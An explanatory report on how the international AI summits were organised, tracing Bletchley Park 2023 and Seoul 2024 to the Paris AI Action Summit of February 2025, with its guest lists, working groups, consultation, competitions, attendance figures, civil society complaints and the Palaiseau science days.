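# How the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 was organised, from the science days to the Grand Palais

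## From the closed meeting at Bletchley Park to a six-day programme in Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) held at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that the United Kingdom started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in 2026. At each summit, heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers meet for a day or two, and the host tries to get as many governments as it can to support a common text that is not legally binding.

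The British hosts kept their AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park small, with about 150 people, and limited it to the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. France kept the leaders' meeting but made it part of a longer programme, from 6 to 11 February 2025, which the French government called AI Action Week. The week began with a scientific conference and a weekend of cultural events, followed by a forum, a session of heads of state and government, and a business day. It also included about a hundred side events. According to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers expected almost 100 countries at the summit itself and more than a thousand guests from companies and civil society.

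### Why Bletchley was small

Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, announced the Bletchley Park summit in June 2023. Matt Clifford, an investor in technology start-ups, was one of Sunak's two representatives for it and had about ten weeks to prepare. Clifford explained the guest policy in a series of posts on X. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, the around 100 places would be split roughly equally among cabinet ministers, chief executives of leading AI companies, academics, and people from civil society. Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War, is a small site, and Clifford wanted a focused discussion, unlike the UN climate conferences or the big technology fairs.

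Many start-ups and investors had hoped to attend, but Clifford said a summit on frontier risk needed only the companies that build the most powerful models. The trade publication Tech Monitor quoted his argument more fully. He said companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, while everyone else should be free to innovate, and denied that this was an attempt to let the giants "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. Ryan Carrier, who heads the AI standards group ForHumanity, disagreed, telling Tech Monitor that governments and large companies alone cannot see all the harm AI does to people. Ekaterina Almasque of the investment firm OpenOcean objected that nobody can write sensible rules for start-ups without any start-ups present.

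More people came than Clifford had planned for. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at approximately 150 representatives. Some press reports kept the earlier figure of around 100, including UKTN's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published just after the event. The higher figure is more credible. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* list of confirmed attendees (2023), last updated on the eve of the meeting, has 120 entries excluding the host: 27 governments, 7 international organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and industry groups. Even with only one person from each, attendance would have been above 100 without counting the British delegation.

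The list is also broader than Clifford's rule about companies. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also Sony, Salesforce, Palantir and the security firm Darktrace, none of which was known for building the largest general-purpose models.

### Day one: a plenary and eight roundtables

The first day, 1 November, opened with a plenary. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* programme (2023) lists Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, as the first speaker, followed by countries at the front of AI development and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had set up that year to test advanced models. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned delegates that the computing power behind recent AI had grown by a factor of ten million in ten years, and that nobody in the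 room knew how the next jumps would translate into new abilities or harms.

The delegates then split into four groups to discuss the risks, and later split into four groups again to discuss what to do about them.

| Round | Subject | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the risks | Misuse of frontier AI, including in biological and cyber attacks | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister |
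| Understanding the risks | Unpredictable leaps in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Understanding the risks | Loss of human control over advanced AI | Josephine Teo, Singaporean communications minister |
| Understanding the risks | Effects on society: elections, bias, crime, inequality | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| Improving safety | What developers should do to scale up responsibly | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary |
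| Improving safety | What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| Improving safety | What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment |
| Improving safety | What scientists should do | Angela McLean, UK government chief scientific adviser |

Researchers from the Taskforce, which the government was turning into an AI Safety Institute, opened every roundtable with a presentation of early results. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice once the user's messages contained hints of a working-class background. Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior civil servant for digital technology, described the presentations to members of Parliament a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Mian admitted that much of the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

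The UK government published conclusions from all eight groups that same day in its *AI Safety Summit 2023* roundtable summaries (2023), with about half a dozen points for each group. Champagne's group concluded that models of the GPT-4 class made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Yi Zeng's group noted that a developer who releases a dangerous model openly can never withdraw it. Teo's group found that the AI of 2023 was fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule out such a risk from later systems. It even mentioned a possible pause in some frontier development.

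Schaake's group, which had the widest subject, called the societal risks of existing AI systems an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In the second round, Donelan's group wanted companies to improve their safety policies within months, but regarded those policies as a baseline that could not replace government standards. McLean's group wanted sellers of AI to have to prove that it was safe. The day ended with a panel on AI in education and closing remarks from Donelan.

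The Bletchley meeting was closed in the sense that nobody could attend without an invitation and the organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables. The chairs still reported back on a livestream at the end of the afternoon, and the written conclusions were online by the evening. The summaries name only the chairs, so the public could not learn who had argued for what. When the MPs asked where agreement had been hardest to reach, Clifford declined to discuss individual contributions but gave three themes: whether developers should release powerful models openly, how many kinds of harm "safety" should cover, and what becomes of countries that use AI but cannot afford to build it.

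Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that company representatives had admitted to making products they did not fully understand. She compared their presentations on safety policy to "school kids marking their own homework", and said that many people from research institutes, campaign groups and governments had told the companies this was not good enough. The official summary of the developers' roundtable puts a similar criticism far more mildly: the companies are "making significant progress" and their policies "need to evolve further". One minister's account is thin evidence about eight conversations, but it suggests that people spoke more bluntly in the meetings than the hosts wrote afterwards.

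### Day two: two meetings at once

On 2 November, Sunak chaired a small session with its own invitation list while Donelan reconvened the ministers of all 28 countries.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the session, lists the members of Sunak's group as the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. Clifford said the organisers had invited nine AI developers. Seven were American companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The organisers added Elon Musk's xAI and the young French firm Mistral, which they wanted to speak for openly released models. The statement lists ten companies because it names Google and Google DeepMind separately.

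China attended the ministers' meeting but not Sunak's. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, asked whether the Chinese government had refused to sign up to model testing. Clifford answered that there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had planned from an early stage to hold one session only for "like-minded" countries. He said the testing they had in mind was intrusive and touched on national security, so it needed governments that already worked together on security. He added that Chinese and Western AI companies had no customers in each other's markets. This is the organisers' account, given after the event, but it fits the programme of 16 October, which already included a small group led by the Prime Minister and a parallel meeting of Donelan's counterparts.

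The record of the ministers' discussions that day is blander. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* summaries for 2 November 2023 cover three further roundtables, on priorities up to 2028, next steps for cooperation, and the fields where AI was already useful, such as public services and climate adaptation. In the most pointed passage, some ministers feared that deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio) would interfere with the many elections due in 2024, and the participants called for governments and industry to act together quickly.

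### What the governments and companies agreed

The two-day meeting produced three texts: a declaration, a plan for safety testing and an agreement to produce a scientific report. All the countries present backed the declaration and the report, but only the governments and companies in Sunak's session backed the testing plan.

First, on 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or a failure of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed on an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies in response, including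 tests for models and more openness from companies. The text lets each country classify risks in its own way. Clifford called it a communiqué that creates no formal obligations, and said the drafters had needed to keep it at a high level. Its main novelty was that it was the first statement of its kind that both the United States and China had signed. New Zealand, which was on the list of attendees, joined only in October 2024.

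The plan for safety testing came from Sunak's smaller group and is more specific. Governments would build their own capacity to test frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They would share results where they safely could and work towards common methods. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. This too was voluntary, and Clifford conceded to the MPs that any party could in theory withdraw the next day. He explained that the British institute wanted to test each model in the form the public would get, and was not asking for the weights, the numerical parameters that a developer would have to hand over for full access.

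All the countries present also backed a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, with the working title "State of the Science". The UK commissioned the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing, and the 28 countries were to nominate experts to an advisory panel. Clifford cautiously compared the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The British government said in Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* that the writers would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. They had about six months, because the report was due before the next summit.

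Clifford told the MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. By that standard they did well. The chair's summary also lists bolder ideas that participants raised but left for later meetings, with nobody committing to them. Some wanted governments to presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, with thresholds it would have to pass before release. Others wanted the state to test models during training, or wanted an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

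### The people who were not there

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, had coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, and Adam Cantwell-Corn (2023) presented it on the group's behalf in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States. They called Bletchley a "closed door event" at which a few corporations would help to shape the rules for their own products, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had no proper say. They also objected that the government preferred to talk about remote catastrophes when people were already losing jobs or loans through decisions by algorithms.

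Sunak had given a reason for that preference in a speech a few days earlier, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. He said that people need not lose sleep over existential risk at present, but that the consequences would be very serious if it came about.

The list of attendees supports part of the complaint. It includes techUK, the technology industry's trade association, but no trade union. Few of the 27 visiting governments were from poorer countries. Only three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), though Brazil, India, Indonesia and the Philippines also attended. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology, all civil society groups known for work on present-day harms, had places. So did the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute, both of which Cantwell-Corn named as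 signatories of the letter. The letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" is fair, but "excluded", which some of the campaigners said in their own comments, is too strong for anyone except the unions.

The organisers' first reply was that they had listened beforehand. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* summary of pre-Summit engagement (2023) acknowledged that attendance was limited and pointed to 24 events with hundreds of people and organisations, several run with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. A separate series, the AI Fringe, ran in London and elsewhere in Britain at about the same time, expressly to give a platform to groups that such discussions tend to leave out. Mian gave the second reply at the parliamentary hearing, saying that the supposed split between campaigners who care about present harms and companies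 that care about distant ones was "massively oversold", and that the civil society groups at the summit covered both.

These replies answer the complaint about the summit's subject matter better than the complaint about who was invited. Bias and social harm did have their own roundtable and demonstration. But the government opened its consultation only after fixing the summit's five objectives in early September, and it said the partnership events were meant to bring in "domestic voices", which did not help people in Nairobi or Manila to be heard. Mian did not explain the lack of unions. Some participants shared the critics' view. Van Huffelen wanted unions, workers and more of the Global South at future summits, and McLean, reporting from the scientists' roundtable, said the conversation had to belong to everybody.

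The small meeting at Bletchley Park also had defenders, or at least its mix of countries did. Julian David, the head of techUK, told Computer Weekly that he had wondered whether like-minded countries would do better on their own, but changed his mind after seeing China and the United States in one discussion.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Bletchley participants had agreed on a "mini virtual summit" within about six months, with South Korea as co-host, and a full meeting in France a year later. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was still compact and kept the two-level structure of Bletchley's second day, with a small group of leaders and a larger group of ministers. On 21 May the leaders met online, and ten countries and the European Union issued a declaration. These were the same eleven parties that had sat with Sunak in the small session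 on testing. On 22 May the ministers met, and 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, adopted a statement. Companies such as Samsung, Naver, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also took part. The subject had begun to widen, as the ministers' statement covered not only safety but also innovation and inclusivity, which became major themes in Paris.

### The six days in Paris

Clifford told the MPs in November 2023 that future hosts would decide the scope of their own meetings, but that Korea and France had agreed to host on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits. He then left the hearing to hand over to the French negotiating team. The French made their summit much broader. Roxanne Varza (2025), the summit's envoy for innovation and culture, said in *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F* that Bletchley had been about limiting a threat, and that Paris would still discuss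 risks but would also show the opportunities.

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained the larger format in the press kit. The preparations had emphasised inclusiveness, with working groups of outside experts and organisations taking part from the summer of 2024. People around the world had told the organisers that they did not want to be passive consumers of AI. Bouverot also wanted to demystify the technology, which required a week of public demonstrations rather than a closed meeting. Part of the difference from 2023 is that France put academic discussions and fringe events into one official calendar with the summit. Britain had both too, but they took place outside the summit, mostly before it began.

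The calendar in the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) moves from science to culture, then to politics and business. The sequence went ahead as planned. On the morning of 10 February, Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that two days of scientific debate and two of cultural events were over.

The programme was much less open than its size suggests. The French Ministry of Culture's *Madame Rachida Dati, ministre de la Culture, annonce le week-end culturel* promised everyone free entry to the cultural weekend on 8 and 9 February. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI Action Summit Conference* named researchers, industry leaders, policymakers and experts as the audience for the scientific conference but gave no rule for admission. Guests needed an invitation to the Grand Palais, as at Bletchley. Varza warned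 that an invitation to another part of the summit did not automatically admit anyone to the business day at Station F, a start-up campus in the city. The French government's press kit also lists a cyber crisis exercise for 250 to 300 specialists among the last day's side events.

| Date (2025) | Place | Segment | Intended audience | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 February | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Palaiseau | Science days: the conference "AI, Science and Society" | Researchers, industry leaders, policymakers, other experts | No rule in the institute's announcement |
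| 8 February, 9.30 to 21.00 | National Library of France, François-Mitterrand site | Cultural weekend: talks, workshops, cartoons, film | General public, including families | Open and free |
| 9 February, 10.00 to 18.00 | Conciergerie, a medieval palace in central Paris | Cultural weekend: art exhibition and classes with artists | General public | Open and free |
| 10 February | Grand Palais | Forum: talks, round tables, demonstrations | Governments, companies, civil society, researchers, artists, journalists | By invitation |
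| 10 February, evening | Élysée Palace | President's dinner | Heads of state and government, a few leading figures in AI | By the President's invitation |
| 11 February | Grand Palais | Leaders' session | Heads of state and government; senior guests from companies, civil society and international organisations | By invitation |
| 11 February | Station F | Business day | Companies of all sizes, investors, financial institutions | By separate invitation |
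| 11 February | École Normale Supérieure, Ministry for the Ecological Transition and other places in Paris | Side events, including meetings on democracy and the environment and the cyber crisis exercise | Varied with the subject | No common rule in the official programme |

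## Who was invited to Paris, and by what route

The Élysée, the French President's office, said in a background text of 7 February 2025, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2025), that more than a thousand representatives of companies and civil society would come "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit" and because they wanted to take part in the debate. Matt Clifford's rule for companies at Bletchley, that they had to build frontier models, had been narrower but easier to check. The French criterion had no quotas or thresholds, so the organisers could invite almost anyone. It also favoured people who already liked the French programme, although some of the guests were quite critical of it.

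Some people took part in the week by invitation, some got to the Grand Palais through working groups or competitions, and many others attended events that required no invitation.

| Route | Who decided | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| State invitation | French government | Forum and leaders' session; for heads of state and government, also the President's dinner |
| Personal invitation to company heads, researchers and other prominent people | French President and summit team | Forum; for a few, also the leaders' session or the dinner |
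| Work in the steering committee or a contact group | Summit team | A stronger case for an invitation to the Grand Palais |
| Call for public-interest projects | International selection committee | A showcase at the Grand Palais on both days |
| Call for "AI Convergence" challenges | Jury from several ministries | Presentations at the Grand Palais on 10 February and Station F on 11 February |
| Media accreditation | Summit team, or the ministry hosting an event | The summit; separately, some side events |
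| Invitation through a business network | Organisers of the business day | Station F |
| Open registration | Host of each event | Some side events |
| Free public entry | No selection | Cultural weekend |

The science days stood apart from all this, because the French academic community organised them itself.

### Governments

Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital technology, told members of parliament in March 2025 that France had invited countries from all over the world, including those that build no well-known models (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). The French government had explained in its press kit that it wanted this breadth because only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none.

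India's Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit with Macron. The European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné* (2025) announced that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, would attend with the two vice-presidents responsible for technology and industry. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's Prime Minister, also spoke in Paris. China took part and supported the summit statement. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom took part but declined to sign the statement.

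Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation. Reuters named two of its members, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, both from the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. No technical staff were coming from the US AI Safety Institute, the government body for testing advanced models. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) attributed this to three unnamed people, two of them close to the planning. Government testing of frontier models had been the main practical result of Sunak's small session at Bletchley, so the delegation was leaving out the people best placed to continue that work.

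### Company heads and other personal guests

There were several levels of invitation for individuals. The basic one admitted a guest to the forum on 10 February. A smaller number could also attend the leaders' session the next morning. France had promised "leading figures from civil society" for that session in a November 2024 note to EU ministers. Macron's dinner at the Élysée was more exclusive still. The American Bazaar expected Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google to be among the company heads at the summit. Macron also hosted a meeting between European leaders and chief executives at the Élysée on the afternoon or evening of 10 February, before the dinner, according to EU Reporter's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné*.

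Even inside the Grand Palais, some rooms had their own guest lists. The Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that brings states, companies and campaigners together on global problems, was the summit's "multi-stakeholder coordinator". Its programme, set out in *The Forum’s Guide to the AI Action Summit* (2025), included a closed discussion on AI in Africa with the World Economic Forum and the French-African Foundation, planned for the morning of 10 February in one of the building's side rooms.

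The next day's events were also a mix of open and closed. The Peace Forum planned a closed meeting for African digital ministers and an invitation-only dinner on disinformation in Africa, where guests could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. During the ministers' meeting, anyone who had registered could attend an event on AI and development that the Forum ran with the French Development Agency elsewhere in Paris.

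### The committee and the working groups

A steering committee of governments, international institutions, academics, companies and civil society set the general direction of the preparations and met five times. Under it, five contact groups worked on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. A French envoy led each group, and India co-chaired the one on governance.

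Official figures for both bodies differ. The Élysée counted some 40 countries and international institutions on the committee and more than 700 participants in the groups, while the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs counted some 30 and more than 800. The reason for the different committee figures is unclear. The ministry's figure of 800 may be a mix-up, because Bouverot, Macron's envoy, wrote in the press kit that her team had involved more than 700 people in the groups and had separately consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations.

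The group on public-interest AI had more than 200 members and had met three times since June 2024. The group on the future of work had almost 40 representatives, including some from trade unions and employers' associations, whereas no union had a place at Bletchley. The group on trust brought together more than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies.

Members had a good claim to an invitation under the Élysée's criterion, since months of unpaid meetings are fairly strong evidence of commitment. But in its press kit the French government did not promise them a seat, and it would have struggled to seat everyone who had helped, because the Grand Palais had places for little more than a thousand guests from outside government. More than 500 organisations had also attended five civil society meetings, and the government put the total number of people and bodies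 involved in the preparations in the thousands.

The groups had a more direct influence on what the guests saw, because they proposed the summit's "deliverables", the studies, tools and standards that France wanted to present in February. For example, the future of work group prepared a network of observatories to measure how AI affects jobs.

### A consultation with 11,661 participants

Five organisations ran a public consultation in support of the summit. They were Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute at the École Normale Supérieure, the think tank The Future Society, the French National Digital Council and Make.org, a company that runs online debates. The consultation opened on 18 September 2024. Citizens could submit ideas and vote on them, and experts could send written contributions. Make.org's *AI and Democracy* invited answers in English or French until 15 November.

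The citizens' part closed on 4 November. Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* reports 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and 121,325 votes. The Future Society led the other part, which involved more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations.

The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* called this the most extensive engagement that had ever preceded a global AI summit. The organisation was praising its own work, but the claim is probably right, since before Bletchley the British government had pointed to 24 events with hundreds of people. The word "global" deserves more caution because participants had to write in one of two European languages. Unlike the other routes, the consultation carried ideas to Paris rather than people. Its organisers promised to publish a summary and present it to the summit team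 in December, about two months before the leaders met.

### Fifty projects and 35 challenges

The Peace Forum's competition for public-interest projects was probably the most realistic way into the Grand Palais for a small organisation without connections in Paris. Applications were open from 5 September to 7 October 2024. Only organisations could apply, according to Media India Group. The Forum received 770 applications from 111 countries, and an international committee chose 50.

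The Paris Peace Forum announced the winners on 16 January 2025 and stressed that they came from 28 countries, 22 of them in the Global South. The projects were unevenly distributed, however. Those 22 countries had 24 projects between them, while the United States alone had 12 and France seven. Nationality is a rough guide, because several projects from rich countries worked elsewhere. The American project CervicAId was meant to improve screening for cervical cancer in Africa, and a French team was helping Senegal carry out its national AI strategy.

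Some of the winners were well known. Microsoft was chosen for a system that monitors deforestation in the Amazon, and Meta for a map of the world's trees made with the World Resources Institute. Other winners included a Vietnamese maker of soil sensors and a Nigerian firm whose software reads books to blind people. Eighteen projects dealt with the UN's development goals, 14 with governance and crisis response, and 13 with trust and information. Only five dealt with work or culture, although both were prominent in the summit's own programme.

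A place among the 50 could come with a slot in the programme as well as a stand. Everyone.AI, an American non-profit concerned with child development, was one of the 50, and the Forum's guide lists a slot on 10 February for it to launch an international coalition on AI and children.

The General Secretariat for Investment, which manages the French state's investment plan France 2030, ran the second and much quicker competition, the "AI Convergence" challenges. Entrants could propose a contest such as a hackathon, a project that would have first results by February, or a finished product for a problem nobody had yet solved. They had from 25 November to noon on 5 December to apply, and the selection committee was to meet the following day (French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, 2024).

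The jury picked 35 of more than 100 applications. The French government's *France 2030* (2025) reported over 700 participants in these challenges and more than €1 million in prize money. Teams from outside France led over a third of the challenges. Selection came only two months before the summit, so results were uneven. The Indian group CivicDataLab could present a flood-planning platform already in use in several Indian states, whereas a European challenge on measuring carbon in farmland had not yet started.

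La Ferme Digitale, a French association for farming technology, won places in both competitions with the same project, a set of open AI tools for agriculture. France ran a third call, AI for Efficiency, for companies and public bodies that could show successful uses of AI, and planned to exhibit some commercial examples at the forum.

### Events, journalists and the general public

An organisation could also get into the official calendar by hosting its own event. About 100 "Road to the Summit" events took place around the world in the months before February. These are easy to confuse with the hundred or so events in Paris during the week of the summit, partly because the organisers treated the side events of 11 February as the end of the same series.

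The organisers set the conditions for those side events in an AI Action Summit charter. A host had to apply with a description of the event, hold it in or near Paris on 11 February, charge nothing for entry and write a report afterwards. Hosts also had to agree to "promote the AI Action Summit and its objectives", which was probably awkward for groups that wanted to criticise it. The French state would not contribute any money, but hosts could use the summit's logo. Groups could also hold events without the logo, and some events went ahead independently of the government.

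France told EU ministers in the November note that it would invite the press throughout the summit, a more generous policy than at Bletchley, where journalists could not attend the roundtables. Side events could have separate procedures. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces approved journalists only for particular sessions of its talks at the École Militaire, and warned them that applying did not guarantee accreditation.

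The business day had its own admission system. La French Tech's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) shows that the day was part of the official programme, but entry was partly through business networks. France Digitale, a start-up association that co-organised the day, told its members to use their membership code to get a ticket. The association expected more than 2,000 people, about twice the number of non-government guests at the Grand Palais. People with no invitation, project or professional network could still go to the cultural weekend.

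### How many came

Estimates of attendance agree more closely on the number of people than on the number of countries. Before the summit, the French government expected more than a thousand guests in addition to official delegations. Afterwards, *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS, put the total at more than 1,000 participants, including several dozen heads of state. These figures are round and probably not independent, but by either one the Paris meeting was at least six times as large as Bletchley, which had about 150 people.

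The American Bazaar reported 80 countries before the event, and the French government reported almost 100. The summit statement, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), gives the highest figure, "over 100 countries". It counts the countries of all participants, including researchers, campaigners and business people. The figure could therefore include countries that sent no government delegation, so it is not directly comparable with the 28 governments at Bletchley.

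### The complaints and the organisers' answer

On the summit's last day, Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that civil society organisations had found it extremely difficult to get a ticket. DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. According to Komaitis, governments had no direct contact with outside groups on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second, and produced a final text based only on their own input.

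The point about the first day is too sweeping, because European leaders met chief executives at the Élysée on 10 February. But that meeting suggests that the people with the easiest access to governments were those who already had it at Bletchley.

Some invited groups also had doubts. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used open copyright licences, was an official participant and spoke on a panel about international governance. In *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact* (2025), Creative Commons welcomed the variety of civil society voices on the panels and said that other organisations had noticed a marked change of tone from the British and Korean summits. It also accepted that groups like itself did not "hold the pen on drafting declarations" and were not in the room with the negotiators.

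Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank on digital policy, had asked for more than this a few days before the summit. It wanted a full and permanent seat for civil society, and funding for organisations that could not otherwise afford to take part. The Élysée's criterion did nothing to help groups that could not pay for the trip.

On the morning of 11 February, while the leaders were in session, civil society groups met in the offices of a Paris law firm for Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance*, an official side event. One of the co-hosts was Connected by Data, which had coordinated the 2023 open letter against Bletchley's guest list. The campaigners were now on the official programme, but they still met separately from the leaders. Over the whole week, it seemed to Caroli that participants other than industry and investors were having "an entirely separate, although very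 lively, summit".

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute in New York, were less interested in getting a better place at the summit. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they argued that workers needed a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all, and that a public agenda of that kind would develop better outside the summit than within it.

Bouverot had answered the complaint about tickets in advance. On 5 February she told members of parliament that more people wanted to come than the Grand Palais could hold, and pointed to the hundred or so other events that week (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Those events were a reasonable alternative for people who wanted to learn about AI or meet others in the field, but not for people who wanted to talk to a minister. Her answer also does not explain how the organisers chose among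 the applicants for a limited number of places.

Chappaz went further at the hearing in March, calling the summit very open and inclusive and saying France had brought everyone together so that all the parties concerned would have a part in the decisions. That is largely true of the projects on display, which companies, researchers and campaigners had worked on for months. It fits the summit statement much less well, since even Creative Commons, an invited speaker, did not expect to help draft it.

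## The science days at Palaiseau

AI Action Week began on 6 and 7 February with "AI, Science and Society", a research conference on the campus of École Polytechnique, an engineering school at Palaiseau, outside Paris. The host was Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a group of six engineering schools that includes École Polytechnique. Academics ran the conference, but Thierry Coulhon, the president of IP Paris, said in News Tank's *IA : « Conséquences incroyables sur l'économie, la société, l'humanité »* (2025) that the Élysée and the summit's secretariat had suggested it. Coulhon already knew the Élysée, having been Macron's adviser on education and research from 2017 to 2020.

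The suggestion suited IP Paris, which was already planning an event to launch its AI research cluster, Hi! PARIS. The French government had created nine such clusters around universities, with €360 million in funding. IP Paris runs Hi! PARIS with partners including the business school HEC Paris and the national research bodies CNRS and Inria, and the cluster had secured €70 million over seven years. Coulhon wanted to triple the number of doctoral students and teach AI to ten times as many undergraduates. He said that promoting Hi! PARIS was one of his responsibilities at the conference.

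The organisers first planned a narrower meeting called "Science for AI, AI for Science", on the mathematics behind AI and the uses of AI in other sciences. They soon added AI's effects on society, and invited economists and political theorists as well.

### The organisers and the audience

Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and Inria, was the general chair, and the mathematician Eric Moulines of École Polytechnique was the local chair. IP Paris' *AI, Science and Society* lists both among the ten members of the scientific committee. All ten worked at French universities or public research bodies, including CNRS, Inria and the atomic energy commission CEA. No company had a seat, though researchers from Meta, Google DeepMind and IBM were among the speakers. Coulhon had expected some of the usual rivalry between French institutions and was pleased to have avoided it by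 involving the other clusters from the start.

Getting into the science days was much simpler than getting into the Grand Palais. On 8 January, ENSAE Paris, one of the member schools, published Coulhon's invitation with a link for online registration (*Inscrivez-vous pour participer à la conférence "AI, SCIENCE AND SOCIETY" !*, 2025). Coulhon set no conditions in the letter and advised people to book soon. He expected more than 4,000 people, whom he described as scientifically and economically well informed. The organisers later had to close registration.

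Slightly fewer came. IP Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) gives a final count of more than 3,800 participants, about 25 times as many as at Bletchley. They included students, entrepreneurs and staff of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares economic policies. The same account gives 94 speakers, whereas Coulhon had spoken of about thirty, probably thinking only of the main stage. The organisers put both days on YouTube. Ana-Paula Correia, an education researcher working in North America, watched the talks there and later wrote about them.

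### The programme

IP Paris planned two days of ten hours each. The symposiums took up half a day and seem to have run four at a time, so attendees could follow only some of them.

| Day and time | Session | Speakers or subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 9.15 | Inauguration | Anne Bouverot, Thierry Coulhon, Laura Chaubard of École Polytechnique |
| 9.35 | Plenaries | Eric Xing, Emmanuel Candès, Asuman Özdağlar |
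| 11.50 | Roundtable | Where foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) are leading |
| 14.00 | Four symposiums | Generative AI; foundation models in theory and practice; large language models; trustworthy AI |
| 17.00 | Plenaries | Bernhard Schölkopf, Yann LeCun |
| 18.10 | Fireside chat | Michael Jordan, Yann LeCun, Bernhard Schölkopf, Stéphane Mallat |
| 7 February, 9.15 | Four symposiums | Sustainability; the mathematics of machine learning; health; education |
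| 14.00 | Plenaries | Michael Jordan, Yoshua Bengio, Danielle Allen, Erik Brynjolfsson, Philippe Aghion |
| 17.50 | Roundtable | From building AI to living in a world built on it |
| 18.30 | Closing speech | No speaker listed |

The organisers' final figures differ slightly from this plan, with seven symposiums instead of eight, and nine roundtables, most of which must have taken place within the symposiums. Jordan also seems to have given his lecture on the first day, since both Correia and the news agency AFP reported it then.

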